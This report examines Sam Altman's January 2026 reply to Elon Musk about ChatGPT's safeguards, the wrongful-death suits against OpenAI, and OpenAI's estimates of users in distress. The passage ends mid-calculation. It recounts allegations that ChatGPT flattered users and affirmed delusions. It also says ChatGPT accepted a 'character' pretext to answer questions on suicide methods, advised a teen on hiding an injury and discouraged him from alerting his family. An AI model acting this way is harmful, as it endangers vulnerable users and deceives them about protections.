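# Sam Altman's January 2026 Defense of ChatGPT's Safeguards for Vulnerable Users

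## What did Altman say, and what was he answering?

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the company's treatment of vulnerable ChatGPT users in a public reply to Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rival AI company xAI. In fewer than 200 words on Musk's social network X, Altman mainly argued that OpenAI has to protect fragile people without spoiling ChatGPT for everyone else. Almost a billion people used ChatGPT by then, a little over three years after its release in November 2022. Some used it as a kind of therapist, and several families had sued OpenAI over deaths to which they alleged the chatbot had contributed.

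### Two founders in court

Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026), their rift dates from 2017, when Musk proposed taking full control. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023.

When Musk and Altman clashed in January 2026, Musk was suing OpenAI and its investor Microsoft for up to $134 billion. He alleged that OpenAI had defrauded him by becoming a for-profit business after he had given it about $38 million, which he said was roughly 60 percent of its seed funding (NDTV, 2026). The week before the clash, OpenAI had called the suit part of "a broader strategy of harassment" meant to slow it down and help xAI. X Corp. and xAI were also suing Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas, where OpenAI (2026) filed a brief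 on February 2.

Neither suit was about harm to ChatGPT's users. By the time the first suit went to trial, Musk was asking for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. In May, a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In January, before the trial, each man had a large financial interest in the other's reputation for safety.

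### The posts

The exchange began on Monday, January 19, when Musk shared a report of a murder-suicide by a man who had held delusional conversations with ChatGPT. Musk called the case "diabolical", claimed that ChatGPT had "convinced a guy" to do it, and said that a safe AI must be "maximally truthful-seeking and not pander to delusions".

Early the next morning, Musk shared another post, by DogeDesigner, an account that Asianet Newsable described as a crypto-focused influencer. The post linked ChatGPT to nine deaths among teenagers and adults since its release in 2022, and counted five as suicides. Musk wrote above it, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT."

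The post claiming nine deaths gave no independent source for its count. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths*, citing Forbes, reported that nobody had been able to verify the claim, though the posts drew millions of views. NDTV paraphrased the post as saying ChatGPT had "caused" the deaths, while Business Insider's *The gloves are off* wrote that the post "linked" its use to them, a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. Business Insider counted at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI at the time, so nine was not far from what families were alleging in court. But no court had yet tested those allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't show how many deaths ChatGPT caused.

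Altman answered within hours in a post that Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* printed in full. He began by saying that Musk sometimes complains that ChatGPT is "too restrictive" and then "in cases like this" claims that it is "too relaxed". He said that almost a billion people use it and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". OpenAI would keep doing its best and felt "huge responsibility", he wrote, but these were "tragic and complicated situations that deserve to be treated with respect". In a sentence that several headlines used, he added that "It is genuinely hard" because OpenAI has to keep vulnerable people safe with "guardrails" that do not stop anyone from getting good use out of its products. The rest of the post, more than a third of it, was about Tesla and Grok.

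### What the reply commits OpenAI to

Little of this can be checked as it stands, apart from the number of users and the claim that some of them may be fragile. Because that claim says only "some" and "may be", hardly anyone would dispute it about a product of that size. Altman had made the point in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. He wrote then that the company did not want its AI to reinforce the beliefs of a user "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion", The Decoder reported.

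Scale matters to the argument because, among almost a billion people, some will die by suicide in any year, whatever software they use. Deaths among ChatGPT's users therefore do not by themselves show that ChatGPT contributed to them. But the number of users is also no evidence of how the chatbot treated any particular person. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, complained that Altman "almost waves away" the toll as an inevitable consequence of popularity. That is a little harsh, since Altman wrote of tragedy and responsibility in the same post, but he did explain why fragile people would use ChatGPT without addressing what happens to them in its conversations.

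Altman's phrase "huge responsibility" expresses a sentiment, and one he had voiced before January. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that he had not had "a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched". Fortune (2025) reported the remark alongside his worry about small adjustments to a product that hundreds of millions of people use every day. Altman may well mean it, since he repeated the worry over several months, but his sincerity doesn't help in judging whether the company's measures work.

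In the remaining sentence, about guardrails, Altman stated uncontroversial aims. He also claimed that measures strong enough to protect some users can make ChatGPT worse for the rest. This claim can be tested, but he gave no example of such a measure and no figure for how much worse it makes ChatGPT.

Altman named no specific safeguard. He did not mention crisis hotlines, the detection of suicidal messages, or even age prediction, a system OpenAI launched the same day to estimate whether a user is under 18. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) nevertheless interpreted the post as praise for OpenAI's safety protocols and as an "unusually candid" account of AI safety. The post was perhaps candid about the difficulty, but TechRadar had to supply its own list of protocols, which included disclaimers, referrals to mental health resources and a halt to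 certain conversations.

"Guardrail" is the industry's word for a safeguard, any measure meant to stop ChatGPT from harming a user. OpenAI trains some safeguards into the model, the software that writes the answers, so that it responds to a suicidal message differently from a request for a recipe. Other safeguards work outside the model. For example, a classifier is a separate automated system that scores messages for signs of risk or forbidden content, and OpenAI can use the score to decide what happens next in the conversation.

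ChatGPT also runs on more than one model, and the default model answers users who have not chosen another. The default was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that figures in many of the lawsuits, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI reports its safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Altman did not explain in his post what the "guardrails" were in January 2026, so anyone who wants to know has to consult documents of that kind.

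### Had Musk called ChatGPT too restrictive?

Musk had objected to ChatGPT's restrictions more than once. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Altman complained on Twitter (now X) about users who coaxed racist and sexist answers out of OpenAI's tools and then took offense at them. Musk replied that he opposed any filters on ChatGPT's answers, as Prakash reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (2023), and called it "deadly" to train an AI "to be woke – in other words, lie". Two months later, a user asked ChatGPT whether a person should utter a racial slur, with nobody in earshot, if that would stop a bomb from killing people. ChatGPT answered no, which Musk called "concerning".

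By April 2023, Musk had repeatedly highlighted what he saw as left-wing bias or censorship in ChatGPT (Associated Press, 2023). That November, when xAI introduced Grok, he published a mocking post, which he presented as Grok's work, that referred to "the many other subjects" OpenAI "censors". Pringle (2023), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are arguing over whose bot is better*, described the post as part of a quarrel over which company's chatbot was funnier.

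So Altman had the facts right, but his claim that Musk contradicted himself is weaker. Musk's complaints were about politics, slurs and jokes, not about how a chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. A person can want fewer restrictions in the first case and more care in the second. Musk's post of January 19 also fits what he said in 2022, since he objected both times to an AI that tells people something untrue, whether to avoid offending them or to humor a delusion. He sells a competing product, so one may doubt that he holds this position in good faith, but it is coherent.

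Even if Altman's charge of inconsistency is true, his critic could still be right about this case. Altman's better point, which he only implied, is that OpenAI hears both complaints from the public and has to serve the people who make them with one product.

### Autopilot and Grok

Altman then turned to Tesla. "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot", he wrote. He added that he had ridden in a car using it only once and had thought it "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released". Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

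The official figures are lower than 50. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Of these, 29 were fatal, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 13 of the fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Investigators set aside seven others because the crash was unrelated or Autopilot was not fully engaged, four because another vehicle was at fault, and four because the evidence was inconclusive. The remaining one involved a trial version of Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system. The nearly 1,000 crashes and "over two dozen deaths" in NDTV's background note to the January quarrel match the totals from before this sorting.

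Other counts are higher. Since 2021, American carmakers have had to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. The Verge Today reported that 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under that rule involved Teslas. That count covers Full Self-Driving as well as Autopilot, and the system did not necessarily cause the crash. Unofficial tallies, which include cases outside the United States, had reached 65 reported deaths by October 2025, with 54 listed as verified. Altman gave no source, but his figure is consistent with such a tally. Some people who keep these tallies are not neutral. *Tesla Deaths* (2024), a dataset of claimed and confirmed cases, comes from TSLAQ, a loose group of Tesla short-sellers and skeptics.

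The true number could be higher. NHTSA noted that Tesla does not learn of every crash involving Autopilot, including some severe ones, because of gaps in the data its cars send back. In October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reported that Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9 percent of its reports to the government. By matching the remaining details to local news, Electrek had identified nine fatal crashes that the public knew only as ordinary accidents. Altman's phrase "related to" can be read two ways. "More than 50" is a fair figure for reported deaths in crashes where Autopilot was allegedly in use, but it is several times too high as a count of deaths for which a regulator has faulted Autopilot's design.

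Tesla's Autopilot record has no bearing on ChatGPT or on the case of the families suing OpenAI. It is relevant to Musk's standing as a critic, and it might help in a general discussion of how much risk society accepts from a useful machine, but that discussion would need rates per mile or per user and some agreement on what counts as causing a death. TechRadar also pointed out that roads have rules and an authority to enforce them, while no equivalent body governs how a chatbot should respond to a teenager in crisis.

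Autopilot is an awkward example for Altman. Tesla has long argued that drivers must pay attention, and NHTSA did find inattentive drivers. But Tesla still had to recall about two million cars, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role and faults Tesla for controls too weak to prevent it. Altman had just written that OpenAI expected fragile users, so applying that standard to ChatGPT means asking whether the company had built enough protection for them.

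Altman's only comment on Grok was that he would not "even start on some of the Grok decisions". Readers in January would have understood this as a reference to the sexualized images of real people, including minors, that users had been generating with Grok. On January 16, California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of such images without consent. Landymore recalled an earlier episode in which Grok praised Nazis and called itself "MechaHitler". These are serious failures, but quite different from the ones the lawsuits allege against ChatGPT.

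### After the reply

Musk did not appear to respond, according to Complex, and The Independent's account from the following day also ends with Altman's post. Representatives of the two men did not immediately answer Business Insider's questions. Fortune (2026) reported that by July the two were trading insults on X again, this time about Apple's trade secrets and data centers in space.

Musk's charge against ChatGPT resurfaced sooner, when a deposition from his lawsuit became public in late February. Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026) quotes him as testifying that "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" and "apparently they have because of ChatGPT". The comparison means little without the number of people who use each chatbot, and his claim about ChatGPT rests on the same lawsuits as the post he had shared in January.

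## What was known about the deaths linked to ChatGPT?

Nobody has published the list behind the post Musk shared, so there is no way to confirm which nine deaths it counted. By January 20, 2026, lawsuits and press reports had connected at least eleven deaths to ChatGPT, and relatives or estates had sued over eight of them. Some of these accounts drew on months of chat records, while others drew on much less.

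### Which nine?

According to the version of the post that MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reprinted from Forbes, DogeDesigner wrote that in five of the nine cases ChatGPT's interactions were "alleged to have led to death by suicide". Lawyers also listed five deaths in a November 2025 petition to have eight California suits against OpenAI handled together, which led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Those five were Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. If DogeDesigner started from those five, any four of the other six deaths below would make nine.

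| Person | Age | Died | What linked the death to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Rottenberg | 29 | February 2025 | Chat records and her mother's essay |
| Adam Raine | 16 | April 2025 | Parents' suit, August 2025 |
| Man shot by police during a crisis | 35 | April 2025 | Press reports |
| Man who died of a drug overdose | 19 | May 2025 | Press reports of his chats |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | June 2025 | Father's suit, November 2025 |
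| Zane Shamblin | 23 | July 2025 | Parents' suit, November 2025 |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | August 2025 | Mother's suit, November 2025 |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | August 2025 | Wife's suit, November 2025 |
| Suzanne Adams | 83 | August 2025 | Her estate's suit, December 2025 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 56 | August 2025 | His estate's suit and his own videos |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | By November 2, 2025 | Mother's suit, January 2026 |

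The match is not exact. Rottenberg, Soelberg and Gordon also died by suicide, so a careful count in mid-January would have found at least eight suicides. DogeDesigner may have used an older tally or counted only some of the court cases. The total could also exceed eleven if one accepts looser links to ChatGPT. Police said, for example, that a soldier who died in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025, before his bomb exploded, had used ChatGPT to look up information.

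### Use, failure, harm and cause

As the Las Vegas case shows, "linked to" can mean only that the person used ChatGPT, which by itself is no more significant than using a search engine. It can also mean that ChatGPT failed to help someone who had told it about a crisis. A more serious charge is that ChatGPT made the person's condition worse, perhaps by agreeing with a delusion or discouraging him from talking to his family. The most serious charge is that the person would have lived if he had not used ChatGPT.

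These claims need different evidence. Chat records can prove that a person used ChatGPT, and they usually show whether it offered help. They can also support a claim that it made matters worse, especially if the person's messages became darker after particular answers. But they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and many of the people in these cases were already ill or suicidal. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a family can win without certainty on that point, even if illness also contributed.

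### Adam Raine

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, filed the first of these suits on August 26, 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes his chats at length and is the source of most of what the public knows about them. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework. He had a paid subscription and used the GPT-4o model.

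By late autumn he was telling ChatGPT about loneliness and numbness. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could commit suicide, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". Over the following months, according to the complaint, he asked about methods and ChatGPT answered in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered such resources but often did not.

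In March 2025, ChatGPT at first resisted answering a question from Adam and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was "building a character", and ChatGPT accepted this and answered the question. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT had suggested this excuse earlier by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

After one suicide attempt, he sent ChatGPT a photograph of an injury and asked whether people would notice it, and ChatGPT advised him on covering it up. Later that month he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Shortly before his death on April 11, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents. If the quotations are accurate and the context does not change their meaning, ChatGPT discouraged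 him from a step that might have alerted his family, which goes beyond failing to help.

In the complaint, the family's lawyers also say that OpenAI's classifier, which covers images as well as text, flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user for later conversations, had recorded that he was 16. Yet the lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation and that nobody intervened.

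The lawyers say OpenAI's systems recorded these scores at the time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the scores alone do not show whether anyone at the company saw them or whether the software was set up to act on them. They still suggest that detecting such conversations was easier than responding to them. A rule that ignored every score below 90 percent would have flagged this teenager's conversations 23 times.

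The detection system scored the last photograph Adam sent, hours before he died, at zero for self-harm risk, although the conversations before it made its meaning plain. A system that scores each item separately can miss a risk that would be obvious to a person reading the whole history.

Edelson PC contrasts all this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide the full text of a copyrighted book, since OpenAI evidently could block some requests outright. The comparison is fair for questions about suicide methods, which ChatGPT could have refused to answer while continuing to talk. It is weaker as an argument for ending the conversation, because that could leave someone alone in a crisis, a risk that refusing to reproduce a book doesn't carry.

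In the complaint, the lawyers attribute ChatGPT's behavior to changes in OpenAI's written rules for its models. Until May 2024, they say, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. OpenAI then instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation, but still not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, they add, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care." Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The lawyers treat the timing as evidence that the change led him to use ChatGPT more, but his worsening state could also explain much of the increase.

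### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company's main evidence was that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing's claim that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his cries for help.

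The family's complaint partly supports this account. It describes ChatGPT responding to several explicit statements of intent by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, then continuing the conversation. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether ChatGPT referred him to help than about how much the referrals mattered given its other answers. A hundred referrals is a lot for one person, but it is far fewer than the 377 flagged messages, and the conversation eventually exceeded 650 messages a day by the lawyers' count.

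OpenAI also pointed out that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The complaint contains a similar message, in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history suggests that his suicidal thoughts did not begin with ChatGPT, but it does not refute the charge that ChatGPT made his condition worse. A person with such a history is also the kind of fragile user Altman later described.

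The rest of OpenAI's defense relied on its terms of use. Asianet Newsable reported that the company called Adam's use "unauthorized" because the terms restricted use by people under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The terms also told users that they relied on the product at their "sole risk". The age argument is awkward if, as the family alleges, ChatGPT had stored Adam's age and continued to respond to him. The rule against discussing self-harm is more awkward, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to people who discussed it. PC Gamer reported that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and told reporters that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

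OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. It is doubtful whether that law covers ChatGPT, since the disputed words are the chatbot's own answers.

The full transcripts might settle several of these disputes, but OpenAI gave them to the court under seal, saying the complaint quoted "selective portions" that needed context. Outsiders have only the family's excerpts, which are long and damning, and OpenAI's description of the whole, and cannot check one against the other. OpenAI conceded in a blog post on the day the family sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

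### The seven suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two groups that sue technology companies, filed seven more cases. Four were over suicides and three over delusions in people who survived. The petition that followed attributes the harm in all seven cases, and in Raine, to GPT-4o's memory, imitation of human empathy, tendency to prolong conversations, constant availability and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them).

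The father of Amaurie Lacey, 17, alleges that ChatGPT gave his son information about a method and told him it was there to help. Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree. His parents' case relies on messages from his last hours, in which ChatGPT appeared to encourage him and then praised him about two hours before he died. As quoted, these messages are among the hardest in any of the cases to explain as only a failure to help.

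Joshua Enneking's case bears most directly on what a safeguard should do once it has detected a danger. The petition gives his age as both 32 and 26; other accounts say 26. According to the suit, ChatGPT told him that only "imminent plans with specifics" would go to the authorities, and when he later gave it specifics, nobody came. If that is right, ChatGPT described a safeguard that did not work for him, and he may have believed that it would.

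Joe Ceccanti, 48, had been hospitalized after a psychotic episode that his wife attributes to ChatGPT. According to the suit, he went back to using the chatbot, stopped therapy and died in August. The case depends on proving both that ChatGPT caused or worsened his psychosis and that the psychosis led to his death.

The three survivors are Hannah Madden, 32, Jacob Irwin, 30, and Allan Brooks, 48, whose transcripts outside researchers have since analyzed. All three allege that ChatGPT fed their delusions, and Madden and Irwin say they also became suicidal. Although their suits do not concern deaths, they matter for judging ChatGPT because the plaintiffs can describe what they believed at the time and how its answers affected them.

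The petition is weak evidence of what happened to any one person, because its summaries use the same phrase for all five deaths, attributing each to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". That description fits Ceccanti well, but little in Adam Raine's quoted conversations resembles a delusion. The four new death suits also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's adds manslaughter. The suits are civil cases, and the lawyers cite the criminal law to show negligence.

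### Soelberg, Gordon and Rottenberg

The killing that set off the January dispute took place in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025, when Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him through his car's vents. ChatGPT's replies supported these fears and linked his mother to a demon through symbols in a restaurant receipt. Soelberg had posted videos of some of these conversations online, so the evidence for them does not come only from his relatives' lawyers.

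Adams's estate sued in December 2025, and its suit also blames GPT-4o. Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal case. The two cases are unusual because Adams may never have used ChatGPT, so arguments about a user's own responsibility or the terms of service don't apply to her. Musk's claim that ChatGPT "convinced" Soelberg to kill goes further than the conversations public at the time, which showed ChatGPT confirming his delusions but not telling him to hurt anyone. Those conversations are strong evidence that ChatGPT made him worse, but they don't fully establish that it caused the killing.

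Austin Gordon, 40, was the most recent person in the table to die. Police found his body on November 2, 2025, and in January his mother sued, calling ChatGPT "inherently dangerous" and alleging that long, emotional chats had drawn him toward suicide. Her suit is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored for paying users after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. By the time Gordon died, the Raine suit was more than two months old and OpenAI had announced new protections. His case is therefore more relevant than the earlier ones to what the company did after it had been warned.

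Sophie Rottenberg's case fits Altman's argument better in some ways. She was 29 and had talked for months with ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Her parents discovered the conversations five months after her death, and her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote about them in August 2025. ChatGPT had told her to seek more help, but it couldn't alert anyone who might have intervened, as a human therapist sometimes can. GPT-4o was the default model when she died, though she may have used another. The criticism of ChatGPT in this case is mainly about what it failed to do, which raises the question of what a chatbot should do for someone who treats it as a therapist. Altman was still answering questions about her in October 2026.

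### Where the suits stood in late 2026

Two weeks after Altman's post, on February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted the petition and put twelve California cases under common management. OpenAI had supported the petition, but the Raines and Adams's estate had opposed it. The order froze their cases along with the others until a new judge took over. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to throw out the suit by Soelberg's estate, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing in state court. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

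By August, the California cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 cases by December 1. The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which are harder to prove.

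One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died on April 22, 2026, three months after OpenAI launched age prediction. His family alleges that ChatGPT steered him toward dark philosophy and romanticized ancient suicides. They say that when he asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If these allegations are true, some of the failures described in the Raine complaint continued after GPT-4o was no longer the default model and after Altman said OpenAI would keep doing its best.

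Some suits concern deaths other than suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In a case over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim it didn't know about Adam Raine's plans if his family can show that its systems flagged his messages as he sent them.

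*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples, and they also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Causation is the weakest point in the families' cases, but a state suing over false assurances does not have to prove what caused any one death.

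## How many ChatGPT users were in a fragile state?

OpenAI estimated that between one and three million people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or strong emotional attachment in their conversations with ChatGPT in late 2025. That is well under one percent of users, but enough to support Altman's claim that some users may be fragile. The exact number is much less certain, and it is little help in judging whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

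### Almost a billion

OpenAI's last published count before Altman's post was lower than his. OpenAI claimed "more than 800 million regular users" in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which Axios covered on January 5 in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). It apparently meant weekly users, people who use ChatGPT at least once in a given week. Around December, The Information's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users* had reported a higher figure. On February 27, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it had passed 900 million.

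ChatGPT probably had a little under 900 million weekly users on January 20, and Altman rounded that up by about a tenth. He also didn't specify a period, and a monthly count would normally be higher. Outside estimates were lower. The research firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's monthly users at about 810 million in November, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's weekly count unless the two companies were counting different things. The difference doesn't affect Altman's argument.

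OpenAI had hoped to have a billion weekly users by about the end of 2025, but it was still only approaching that number in late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. On July 31 the company announced more than a billion "active users", CTV News reported. By December it was claiming over 1.2 billion a week, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology site that cited Bloomberg.

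### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) is mainly about improvements to GPT-5, but it also estimates what percentage of users showed signs of distress in a given week. The third column below applies those percentages to 800 million users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
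|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* made the same conversion and called the results "disturbingly large in absolute terms". They are large, but OpenAI qualified every estimate with "possible" or "potential", and retellings tended to drop those words. Landymore, for example, wrote in Futurism that OpenAI had acknowledged that around 500,000 users a week were having conversations "that show signs of psychosis". A worrying message is not enough to diagnose its author, who may be writing a story or asking on behalf of a relative. Strong attachment to a chatbot is not an illness either, although OpenAI tries to count only cases that may come at the expense of relationships,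 well-being or obligations.

The three groups add up to 2.96 million people, but OpenAI noted that some users show more than one kind of risk, so this total counts some people more than once. Someone who is suicidal, for example, may also depend on ChatGPT for company and would then appear in two rows of the table. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million, the size of the largest group. OpenAI has not published the overlap, so the true number could be anywhere between these two figures.

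Even the higher total leaves out many people Altman might have called fragile. OpenAI concentrated on emergencies. It treated isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis and covered depression mainly through its work on suicide and self-harm. A severely depressed user who never mentions suicide might not appear in any row. Someone who is planning suicide but uses ChatGPT only for homework would not appear either.

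### Messages, weeks and years

OpenAI counts a user if one conversation during the week shows the sign, even if everything else he writes is about cooking. The share of messages is smaller than the share of users because it is measured against all messages, including the ones about cooking.

For psychosis and mania, the share of messages with possible signs is a seventh of the share of users who show them. If those users write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a possible sign, or about one in fourteen if they write twice as much. These figures are approximate because OpenAI rounded its percentages heavily.

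For suicide, the 0.15 percent figure for users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the 0.05 percent figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. More than 0.15 percent of users therefore probably gave some hint of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI says ChatGPT's users send billions of messages a week about health care alone, so at least a million messages a week must contain a suicidal indicator, and probably many more.

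The weekly figures also can't be multiplied by 52 to get yearly ones, because the same person may be counted in several weeks. The number of people with possible suicidal plans or intent over a year could range from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if nobody appeared twice. The real number depends on how long people stay in this state and how often they return to it, which OpenAI hasn't reported.

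For similar reasons, the weekly figures are not directly comparable with yearly statistics for the general population. Platformer cited an estimate by the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, that about one in eight Americans between 18 and 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024. ChatGPT's much lower figure of 0.15 percent doesn't mean that its users are unusually healthy, because the American figure covers a whole year and includes thoughts that people never typed into a chatbot.

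### How firm are the estimates?

OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as it refined its definitions and measurements and as people's use of ChatGPT changed. Because these signs are rare, a small change in method can greatly change the estimates. If OpenAI widened its definition of suicidal planning or intent enough to include one more user in every 2,000, the group would grow by 400,000 people, or a third.

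The detection system also misses some real cases and flags some users or messages that are not at risk. OpenAI said it has to accept some of these false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It did not publish error rates with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the true numbers are higher or lower.

There was no earlier baseline to compare the October estimates with, so they can't show whether distress was more common when GPT-4o was the default model. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when ChatGPT was first drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. The Raine family's lawyers say that OpenAI's classifier was scoring Adam's messages for self-harm as early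 as December 2024. If both accounts are right, the company's software was producing warning signs before anyone was using them to measure the problem.

Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year. More than a year later, it does not appear to have done so. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total for weekly users but no new estimate of how many were in distress. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described high-risk cases as "rare" and "uncommon", again without a percentage. In October the company released figures on teenagers, but those reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover time spent using ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and under 2 percent used it for more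 than three hours straight.

If the old percentages still held, 840,000 of 1.2 billion users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would be in each of the other two groups. But there is little reason to assume that the percentages have stayed the same, because OpenAI has since replaced the default model and attracted hundreds of millions of new users.

### How many deaths would one expect anyway?

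A rough estimate of how many users would die by suicide in a year if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone needs only the number of users and a suicide rate. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year covered by its global estimates, according to WHO's *Suicide data*. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the corresponding rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people, after an adjustment for differences in age between populations. For 800 million people, the calculation is:

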